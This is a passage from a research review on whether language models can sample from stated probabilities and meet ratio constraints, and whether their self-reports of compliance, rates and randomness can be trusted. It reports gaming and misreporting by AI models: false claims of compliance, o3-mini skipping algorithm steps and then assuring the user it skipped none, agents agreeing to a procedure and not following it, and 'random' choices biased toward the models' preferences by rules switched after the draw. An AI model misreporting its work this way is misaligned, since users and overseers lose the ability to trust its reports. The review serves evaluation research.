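| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
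| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for answers that are too rare | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training more closely matched the types of distribution used in training, but it seriously damaged the model's other abilities. The reward method nearly avoided this damage, though its error of 0.376 is still large. On the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the stated rate.

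The results were better on tasks with at most six options. Training on coloured balls in an urn and on opinion surveys cut the model's excess error by 61% to 72% on a book-preference task it had never seen. When the prompts for the tasks it trained on left out the probabilities, so that the model had to infer them, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

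Baldelli and colleagues used supervised training on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the correct probability of every possible next token and another on random numbers drawn from the target distribution. Both methods improved sampling by similar amounts and generally did better than String Seed of Thought on the same models.

The side effects varied by model. Scores on school arithmetic problems fell, perhaps because the models had been trained to give short answers without reasoning. On a set of five general tests, Qwen3-14B improved from 68% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 46% to 33% with the version that used token probabilities. The same version made GPT-OSS-20B's exam answers more evenly spread, but far fewer of its replies were valid exam questions, so a tester who counted only the valid ones would see the improvement and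 miss the drop.

Training on broader data may be a better way to keep such abilities. *Spectrum Tuning* trains models on many kinds of tasks with varied valid answers. On new multiple-choice tasks, with examples in the prompt, the trained models predicted the answers better than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

### Tallying and revising for a ratio

To meet a ratio constraint, a model needs to count rather than choose at random. For two statements per question, it could write in groups of two statements and one question. It then only has to track its place in the current group, and the ratio is exact at the end of each group. The result may sound mechanical, so it might be better to write a natural draft, number its sentences, and change the few needed to correct the ratio.

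The evidence that keeping a running tally helps is indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced digits in fairly equal proportions when it could see the earlier ones, and reasoning before answering raised scores on IFBench's constraints. Neither result shows how often a tally would produce an exact 2:1 ratio.

Revision has somewhat better support, since it slightly raised the number of constraints models could handle in Vasileva's tests. For a ratio, a checker's feedback should include the counts. If the feedback is "seven statements and three questions" rather than just "failed", the model can work out that deleting one statement is enough.

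A program can also request several replies and keep one that passes. At the 52% pass rate that Xu and colleagues measured for the ratio group, five independent attempts would include at least one pass 97% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because a model that fails once on a hard request will probably fail again.

Revising a general prompt seems to help less than one might hope, and it can't correct errors specific to one draft, such as one statement too many. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B rewrite its own general instructions over 20 rounds, with checkers scoring the results. The share of IFBench constraints it met rose from 30.0% to 36.5% with the best of nine strategies, which first tested each new prompt on a few examples. A version without this early test ended at 29.5%, which suggests that checking mattered more than rewriting,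 though with only 100 test requests the difference could be partly luck. Even with the best prompt, 23% of the replies that had been fully correct before no longer were.

### Which ability each method tests

These methods can all produce output closer to the stated numbers, but a good score means something different in each case.

| Method | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Plain request, no tools | The model's answer probabilities match the target |
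| String written by the model | Its strings vary enough, and its calculation doesn't favour an answer |
| Random number in the prompt | It can convert a number into the right choice |
| Call to a random number generator | It uses the tool correctly, and the generator has a fresh seed |
| Stated probabilities, drawn by a program | It can copy or work out the probabilities |
| Extra training, then a plain request | The retrained model can sample, whatever the original could do |
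| Revision after a checker's feedback | It can correct a draft once it knows the counts |

Someone building a quiz can use the method with the lowest error. But researchers testing unaided sampling have to turn tools off and keep random numbers out of the prompt, and they should report whether the model wrote any text before answering.

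## What a model's report on its own text is worth

Self-reports such as "this reply keeps a 2:1 ratio" or "word count: 150" are the easiest to test, because a tester can check them against a count of the text.

Stanford AIMS Lab's IFBench page shows a proof about metric spaces that failed to keep a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. Its headings come close to a claim that it met the ratio. They include "Declarative Statement", "Interrogative Statement" and "Declarative Explanation", but the proof contains only one question, under the interrogative heading. Eighteen sentences end in a full stop, so the ratio is 18:1. One of those sentences is a command, so a checker that classified sentences by grammar would get 17:1.

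The headings are labels for the text below them, not a claim that the reply complied, and the label on the question is correct. Their ratio is right, two declarative to one interrogative, so someone who skimmed them might think the reply did comply. The instruction clearly affected the reply, though it seems to have changed the layout more than the sentences.

A model's label for its own text can also be false. Another prompt on the page was a request for at least ten single-word palindromes of five letters or more. The reply lists 13 entries under the heading "Palindromes", including "Able" and "A Santa at the North Pole", which are not palindromes. Only "Racecar" meets all the requirements.

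### When a claim is evidence

Suppose a reply ends with "This reply keeps a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions." The argument for believing it has three premises:

1. The model checked its text against the constraint.
2. It can count well enough to get the right answer.
3. If it had found a failure, it would have reported it.

If all three hold, the text has the ratio. Otherwise, the model could end its reply with the same sentence whatever the ratio.

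How much the claim is worth depends on how often it appears in replies that fail. Let p be the share of replies that pass, a the share of passing replies that contain the claim, and b the share of failing replies that contain it. Then

P(pass | claim) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Xu and colleagues measured an average pass rate of 52% for ratio constraints. If a model claims in every reply that it met the ratio, replies with the claim still pass 52% of the time. If the claim appears in 95% of passing replies and 50% of failing ones, the figure rises to 67%. With the same share of passing replies, it reaches 95% only if the claim appears in 5% of failing ones.

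A model can make mostly true claims even if it is bad at checking. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as judges on 982 pairs of a constraint and a reply. The reply met the constraint in 81.4% of the pairs, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right that often.

### Whether the model checked

When a model puts "word count: 150" at the top of a reply, it writes the number before the text. It may have already drafted the text in its reasoning, or it may have picked a number and tried to write to that length, and readers can't tell which from the line alone.

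Reasoning may mention a check that was never done. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave models worked examples of how to reason about constraints. One example asks for a reply of 50 to 100 characters. Its reasoning ends with "Verify the character count meets the requirement", and the answer follows without a count. The answer has 94 characters, so it meets the requirement, but the reasoning would have read the same if the answer had 140.

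Words that echo a constraint are even weaker evidence that the text meets it. In an example from Ferraz and colleagues, a user asked for a funny Twitter post with no hashtags, and GPT-4-Turbo ended its post with "#NoTagNeeded".

Models that do check may check only part of what matters. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had eight models compare scientific claims with evidence from clinical trials, tables and charts. In ordinary false claims, the error was in the most prominent part, such as a changed number. The researchers also wrote claims in which the most prominent part was true and the error was elsewhere, often in how two facts fitted together. All eight models rejected fewer of these claims on all three kinds of evidence. With charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of those with a less prominent error. GPT-5.4 did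 much better, and its rejection rate never fell by more than 5.4 percentage points.

Giving the models a list of the separate facts didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts combined did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could find the facts but often failed to put them together. When they told Gemini 3.0 Flash to split each claim into parts and check every part, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones.

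This is only an analogy, because checking someone else's claim against a chart differs from checking one's own reply. But a ratio is similarly hard to check, since no single sentence shows whether the reply meets it. A model might confirm that a reply is on topic and contains some questions, then approve it without counting.

Ferraz and colleagues tested something closer to this case. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, list the constraints in a request, criticise its own reply and revise it. This produced relative gains in its score of 4.8% on requests from real users and 1.2% on IFEval. With a perfect list of constraints the gains were 7.3% and 8.0%, so part of the problem was that the model's own lists were flawed. With stronger feedback the gains were 22.0% and 33.8%, so Mistral could evidently repair many failures that it hadn't found by itself. It is an old model, and newer ones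 may well find more.

### Whether it can count

One of Vasileva's constraints requires the reply to contain the sentence "This text contains exactly N words", where N is a numeral equal to the word count of the whole reply. The 15 models met this constraint 22% of the time when it was the only one, and 13% of the time across all prompts that included it.

That is very low for a constraint that is so easy to satisfy. A reply consisting only of the six-word sentence "This text contains exactly 6 words" would satisfy the checker, although it would ignore the prompt's topic. A model could also write 44 words on the topic and then add the same sentence with 50 in place of 6.

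The 22% reflects more than counting ability, though. If the sentence comes early, the model has to choose a number and then write to that length, which is harder than counting a finished text. A reply also fails if it leaves the sentence out, so the share of stated counts that were right may be somewhat higher. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt an unsupported "word count: 150". If the model ran a counting program, the program's output is much better evidence than the sentence.

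*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) provides the most direct comparison of models' claims with recomputed values. It gave six models 200 planning problems, such as choosing which warehouses to open to minimize cost. Each reply had to contain a plan and the cost, profit or other value the plan would achieve. A program then calculated the true value from the plan.

| Model | Wrong values, out of 200 | Median error | Plans that met every constraint |
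|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 13.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 10.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 12.8% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 9.4% | 50.5% |
| o4-mini | 26 | 3.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 20.9% | 44.5% |

The median must cover only the wrong values, because most values were right and the median over all 200 would be zero. Tso and colleagues don't give the cut-off for calling a value wrong, but errors of 10% or more are too large to be rounding. All six models could reason at length before answering, so lack of space for the arithmetic probably doesn't explain the errors.

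Some of Gemini's mistakes were unit errors. It reported one investment return as 105.7 when the true figure was 0.1057. Tso and colleagues describe this as giving a percentage instead of a decimal, but 0.1057 is 10.57%, so the number was also wrong as a percentage. A tester might reasonably count such errors separately, but software that reads the output would still use the wrong number.

A model can give a wrong report of a correct plan. On one problem, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment and then stated a value 2.3 times the true one. It also broke at least one constraint, or gave no usable plan, in 35% of the problems, but only 11% of its stated values were wrong, so many of its plans probably had an accurate total and still broke a rule. These error rates don't carry over directly to a claim such as "this reply keeps a 2:1 ratio", because the models gave a value, not a report of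 whether they had met the constraints.

### Whether it would report a failure

Li and colleagues asked models to check their own compliance. A model first wrote some reasoning and an answer. In a second call, it saw the instruction, its reasoning and the answer, and had to say "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer satisfied all constraints. They told it to repeat the answer unchanged if it said "Yes" and to revise it if it said "No".

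The published scores are for the final answers, with no figure for how often the "Yes" or "No" was correct, but they still allow some inferences. The table shows the percentage of constraints met on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine constraints that depend on one another.

| Model | Test | No reasoning | With reasoning | After self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | IFEval | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
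| DeepSeek-V3 | IFEval | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | IFEval | 86.9 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ComplexBench | 69.8 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ComplexBench | 71.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ComplexBench | 66.9 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ComplexBench | 36.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |

A model that said "Yes" every time and copied its answers would have kept its score. DeepSeek-V3's score rose on IFEval, so it must have flagged some real failures and fixed them. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell because it broke constraints it had already met, either by rewriting good answers or by copying them badly. On ComplexBench, scores fell for 10 of 14 models, so a self-check seems least useful where the instructions are hardest.

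If a score doesn't change, the model may have missed its failures, or it may have found them and revised badly. This makes the study better evidence about self-correction than about self-reports.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) suggests one reason why a model might say "Yes" too often. The researchers showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one condition and in the user's message in the other. The researchers tested all four options of each question this way, so three in four of the answers were wrong, and many "own" answers were ones the model would never have given.

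The six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average gap was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers read the confidence from token probabilities, 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points, respectively.

Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured it, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. So models were too ready to accept any answer, especially one that appeared to be their own.

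At least when asking for a percentage, the researchers also changed "your answer" to "the answer" in one of the two conditions, which may account for part of the gap. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages differed by only 1.5 points between conditions, and Qwen3 30B's by 35.4.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting a model's answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. This is easy to do and would be worth trying for constraints, for example by pasting in a reply and asking whether "this text" has a 2:1 ratio. However, they tested factual and mathematical questions, and a ratio is different because the model has everything it needs to find the answer. The bias could be much smaller if the model counts.

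None of these experiments can distinguish a model that missed a failure from one that noticed it and claimed success anyway. That would require evidence that the model had noticed, such as reasoning that correctly counts seven statements and three questions, followed by a reply that claims a 2:1 ratio. The premise that a model would report a failure is therefore the least tested of the three.

### The case for keeping self-reports

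Between 83% and 90% of the values in ConstraintBench were accurate, depending on the model. That may be good enough for someone who wants a rough figure and can tolerate an occasional bad error. It is riskier when software uses the model's own assessment to decide whether to accept a plan or try again, which Tso and colleagues warn about.

Self-checks can also improve the reply, whether or not the verdict is accurate. On IFEval, 11 of 14 models scored higher after the check than with their first reasoned answer, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%. Part of this gain only recovered what the models had lost when prompted to reason. Of the 13 models in Li and colleagues' published table, 7 scored higher after the check than they had without any reasoning, and 6 scored lower.

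A model's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success. In the earlier example, 95% of passing replies and half of failing replies claimed success. If the remaining replies all admit failure, 90% of those admissions are correct, compared with 67% of the claims. These numbers are invented, but admissions will also be more reliable than claims whenever a model rarely rejects its own good work.

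Detailed claims are also more useful than general ones. A reader can check "Sentences 2, 5 and 8 are questions" in a few seconds and see where the model went wrong, but has to check the whole reply to verify "This reply meets all your requirements".

### How to score replies that contain claims

A model's claim that it complied can change the result it describes. If a reply has six statements and three questions, adding "This reply keeps a 2:1 ratio" brings it to seven statements and three questions, which makes the claim false. Adding the same sentence to a reply with five statements and three questions brings the ratio to 2:1, which makes the claim true.

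The tester should therefore remove such claims before running the checker. The simplest way is to have the model put the requested text inside tags and to score only what is between them. Vasileva recommends this after finding notes that broke the constraint they claimed to meet, such as a note about avoiding the letter "j" that contained a "j". Without tags, the tester needs a written rule for what counts as a claim, and should apply it without knowing whether the reply passes. A claim that the prompt asked for, like the sentence that states its own word count, is part of the text and must stay.

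The checker then scores the remaining text as if the model had made no claim. Whether the claim matched the text is a separate result. Here is how an invented set of 200 replies might come out:

| Reply contains | Text passes | Text fails |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of compliance | 90 | 45 |
| An admission of failure | 2 | 8 |
| Neither | 30 | 25 |

Of the 200 replies, 122 (61%) passed. The model claimed compliance in 135 replies and was wrong in 45 of them (33%). Replies with the claim passed only slightly more often than replies overall, 67% compared with 61%, because the model also made the claim in 45 of the 78 replies that failed.

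The pass rate and the false-claim rate measure different things, so the tester should report both. The tester should also report the number of claims, because a model that never comments on its work makes no false claims, however badly it follows instructions. If the pass rate included a penalty for false claims, a drop could mean that the model got worse either at the task or at describing its work.

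For numerical claims, the tester can also record the size of the error. If a reply gives its length as 150 words and the checker counts 147, the model may have miscounted, or it may have counted "state-of-the-art" as four words where the checker counts one. If the prompt defines what counts as a word, as Vasileva's does, the second case is also an error.

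## What a model's report on its own rates and random choices is worth

A reader can check the claim "this reply keeps a 2:1 ratio" by counting sentences in the reply. The reply isn't enough to check "I choose A 70% of the time", because that claim is about other replies that the reader hasn't seen. It also isn't enough to check "I rolled a die and got 4", because the text would be the same whether or not the roll happened.

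### Stated rates

A model that writes "I choose A 70% of the time" in one call has no record of its answers in other calls, but it can repeat the 70% from its prompt. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o described a 70/30 split correctly but answered A in all 200 calls. A model that sampled perfectly would give the same description, so the description doesn't show whether a model follows the split.

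A tester can check a model's reported rate with a few calls. A model that answers A 70% of the time will give 20 As in a row less than once in a thousand tries (0.7 to the power of 20 is 0.0008). If the model's reported rate is 70% and 20 calls all return A, the tester can ignore the report.

In a harder test of self-knowledge, models predict rates that the prompt doesn't contain. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran such a test using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each evaluation measures a rate under many conditions. One measures, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked models to predict these rates, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step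 with the measured rates, and 0 means no relation.

| Who made the prediction | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
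| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The 0.35 is a correlation, not the share of predictions that were right. A model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% when the true rates are 60%, 70% and 80% gets a perfect correlation of 1, even though every prediction is 50 points too low. So even a high correlation would be poor support for a specific figure such as 70%.

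Other models' averaged answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging may explain part of that difference, because it cancels some of the errors in individual answers. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. So the answers contain some information, but nearly all of it is about how AI assistants behave in general.

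Where a high rate was harmful, the models also predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those they predicted for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

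### Following a rule without being able to state it

Training can teach a model to follow a rule without teaching it to report the rule. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. Agarwal trained one version on recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and rewarded another for leaving them out. None of the training prompts included a rule.

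The trained models avoided all five ingredients about 90% of the time when asked what they would put in a dish, compared with 4% for the original model. But when Agarwal asked them to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid, they named almost none of the five. The average was 0.16 for the version trained on recipes and 0.07 for the one trained on rewards. The original model averaged 0.48, but that figure doesn't measure self-knowledge because the model had no avoidance rule to report.

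The training seems to have suppressed the words themselves. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. This fell to 36% after training on recipes and 14% after training on rewards. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble naming garlic as something it avoids. It didn't help to supplement the recipe training with 20 examples that listed all five ingredients.

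Agarwal also reports a more encouraging result, in which the model's answers about what it would use in a dish correctly predicted 87.8% of its later choices about the five ingredients. Guessing from each ingredient's average would get 77.4%. However, the recipes behind the 87.8% left out garlic only 19% of the time. A model that followed the rule of leaving out all five ingredients in nine recipes out of ten would leave out garlic at least 90% of the time, so the 87.8% seems to describe a model that hadn't learned the rule.

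The study covers one small model, five ingredients and a single domain, with one wording for each question. It shows that following a rule and stating it don't always go together, but not how often one occurs without the other in larger models or with other kinds of rule.

### When the thing reported causes the report

A model's self-report can be accurate by luck or because the model copied something from the prompt. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report.

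They illustrate this with two replies from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times, something it could not do. The description most likely came from the many accounts by human writers in its training data, so how Gemini actually produced the poem need not have influenced it.

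In the second, the researchers set the temperature to 0.5 and asked Gemini whether it was high or low. Gemini answered that it was "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent. The temperature could plausibly have caused this report, since it affects the text and the model can read its own text. But a model that always answered "low" would have given the same answer, and in the researchers' example at a temperature of 1.5, Gemini didn't report the temperature accurately. To find out whether the temperature causes the report, a tester would need to change the setting many times and see whether the answers change with it.

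The same standard distinguishes between some claims about rates. If a model writes 100 coin flips in one response and then reports that 68 were heads, the flips are in its context and can cause the report. If the flips come from independent calls, nothing connects them to the report except that the same model produces both. To report the rate, the model would have to work out what it tends to do.

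That may be easier for a coin flip than for the behaviour Blandfort and Pawar studied. They suggest that training can teach a model to report how it responds to a single prompt, because the computation that produces the response contains the relevant information. No single computation contains a rate across many different situations. But a tester who asks for a coin flip 200 times can send the same prompt each time, and if the model answers immediately with one token, a single computation determines the probability of heads. The model therefore seems able, in principle, to report that probability accurately.

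### Claims to have chosen at random

A model without tools can't flip a coin, but it may write as if it had. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) includes a reply from Llama 3.1, which had to output 1 with a probability of 75% and 0 otherwise. The prompt stated that the model had no random number generator, but the model's explanation still included the step "Flip a fair coin three times."

Such a story can be false but harmless. If the model gives each face of the die a probability of one sixth, token sampling makes its "4" as random as a real roll. But models rarely assign the right probabilities. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, the answer was 7 in 97% of 200 calls, a bias that can't be seen in any single reply.

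Swapping the order of the options can expose a false claim of randomness with few calls. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to choose between two people or two statements without enough information to decide. One simplified example is whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. The models sometimes claimed to have picked at random. Where a model made this claim with the options in both orders, the researchers checked how often it picked the same person or statement both times.

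Random picks would match 50% of the time. A model that always preferred one person would score 100%, and one that always picked option A would score 0%. Across ten models and five sets of questions, 45 of the 50 scores were above 55% and the other five were below 45%. The researchers found the claims by searching for keywords, so they may have included some replies that didn't claim the choice was random, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

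A score near 50% wouldn't have proved that the model was choosing at random either. A model that always preferred the woman in half of the scenarios and always picked option A in the rest would also score 50%.

In a second test, Marcuzzi and colleagues explicitly told the models to answer randomly, which worked for some of them. On one set of questions about stereotypes, the gap between the shares of the two options fell from 65 percentage points to 3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 61 to 59 for Llama 3.1 70B. Either model could describe its answers as random, so a tester has to count the answers to see the difference.

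### Working that comes after the choice

A model's choice can fail to be random even when its reply shows a real random number and a correct calculation. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found this in *Value Leakage* when they asked models to settle a debate between friends by picking one of two weekend activities "completely at random". In separate conversations, the models had rated 100 such activities from 0 to 100 by how much they liked them. The researchers then measured the correlation between an activity's rating and how often a model picked it, which would be near zero if the draws were fair.

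The correlation for GPT-5.5 was 0.82 without tools. It was still 0.53 with a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second, even though the model used the tool in every reply. It fell to 0.14 with a tool that flipped a fair coin.

The clock left room for bias because the models often decided what the number meant after they saw it. Claude Opus 4.7 rated a hike up Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one reply, it got an even number, declared that even meant the first option, and picked the hike. In another, the same rule would have picked the nightclub, so the model used a different rule and picked the hike again. The bias was smaller with a coin, probably because there is an obvious rule, heads for the first option.

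Someone who reads only one of these replies sees a genuine clock reading and a correctly applied rule. The models' reasoning rarely revealed the bias. It usually described the choice as random or as the best attempt a language model could make, and the final replies revealed even less.

Betley and colleagues estimated how many choices the models' preferences had decided with a simple formula:

share decided by preference = 2 × (share of picks that went to the preferred activity − 0.5)

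If a model picks its preferred activity 80% of the time, the formula gives 60%. The other 40% of choices split evenly, which supplies the remaining 20 percentage points of the 80%. This estimate covers a whole set of replies and can't identify which ones were biased.

The models may have picked what they thought was best for the friends rather than what they liked. Betley and colleagues found that the models' stated preferences usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the other explanation. Either way, the choices weren't random, except that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

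Stating the rule before the draw helps, but it isn't a complete safeguard. Betley and colleagues saw models occasionally state a rule and then quietly change it when the result went against their preference. A rule also helps little if the model makes up the number. In the 70/30 test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o applied its rule correctly, but all its numbers fell in the range for A.

If the model's working includes a number, the tester can replace it with one that should lead to a different choice and let the model continue. If the choice stays the same, it doesn't depend on the number. If the choice changes, the model can at least apply the rule, although the number it originally wrote could still have been biased.

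### Steps that leave no trace in the reply

An instruction to run a random number generator specifies a process, and the final text may look the same whether or not the model followed it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied such instructions by telling models to open 50 files one at a time while also giving them a tool that could process all the files at once. The software automatically logged every tool call, so Shin could compare what the models wrote with what they did.

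The main experiment had 240 sessions, ten for each combination of six models and four ways of framing the request. The table shows how far the models followed the procedure.

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | Request from a senior auditor | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 60% | 70% |
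| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 62% | 48% |

In Shin's headline result, the 0% in the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none. This is good evidence that a model's agreement may not predict what it does. It is much weaker evidence that models can't follow a procedure, because the prompt used the plainest framing. When the prompt explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single corrective message was enough in 30 out of 30 sessions.

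Compliance also depended on the task. In further sessions, the models masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even with no batch tool available, but recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time. Shin attributes this to training that rewards the text of a reply and ignores the actions behind it. The results fit that explanation, since recorded reasons appear in the output and a skipped masking step doesn't.

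Nine people then judged sessions from the text alone. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Picking at random among the three labels would have got about five right, so the raters must have been inclined to suspect the model. Language models did somewhat better, averaging 40% to 53% accuracy, while a program that read the tool logs was right at least 95% of the time.

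Shin also offers a proof that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The proof applies only to model behaviour that the text carries no information about. The language models' scores suggest that the text does carry some information about their behaviour, though not enough to rely on.

A wrong answer sometimes shows that a model's account of its process is false. Halstead and Westover told o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to factor 6,340,427 with an algorithm and skip no steps. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so a complete and correct run would have found the factors. The model usually concluded that the number was prime, and it often assured the user that it had skipped nothing. In one example, which the researchers say they chose because it was the most blatant, a summary of the model's reasoning showed it noticing that it had skipped steps and deciding to tell the user the opposite.

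Asking a model for visible steps doesn't guarantee that it carries them out. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave models flawed reports to evaluate, with or without a seven-step procedure for checking them. With the procedure, all 60 replies from the four larger models contained one of the sections it called for, such as a statement of limits, compared with none without it. But only one reply in 60 carried out an actual diagnostic check in either condition, so the headings were no sign that a check had taken place. A reply could still contain useful criticism without such a check, and the study used only three tasks of this kind, with AI raters.

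### The case for asking anyway

The best argument for self-reports is that they take little effort to collect and can suggest what to test. A tester can't try every prompt, but if a model reports that it tends to say 7, 50 calls are enough to confirm it. Some behaviour is also hard to measure directly, such as what a model would do over a long task with many tools. For these cases, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing a model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do. This predicts behaviour about as well as asking about the model itself, and the answers are less flattering.

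Visible reasoning can also reveal things that a log can't. For example, o3-mini's reasoning summary showed that it had decided to mislead the user, which a log of its tool calls would not have shown.

Training may also improve self-reports. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement also didn't carry over well to other behaviours. A simpler option is to let the model look up its own measured rates. Its report would then be as good as the records, which the reader could check directly.

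### Which evidence to prefer

For a claim about a rate, the order of strength is fairly clear:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | How often the model gives each answer to that prompt | Whether one particular answer was random |
| Tool log | Which tools the model called, in what order, and the results | Whether the result decided the answer |
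| Visible working | A calculation that a program can repeat, or an admission | Whether the choice came first |
| Bare assertion | Something worth testing | Whether any of it is true |

For a single draw, such as picking the winner of a raffle, a tool log is more useful than repeated measurement. A thousand test draws could show that the model is usually fair, but not that it was fair in that particular draw. To show that, the organiser would need a log of the random number and a rule fixed before the draw, such as a numbered list of entrants. A program can then apply the rule, and the model only has to announce the name.
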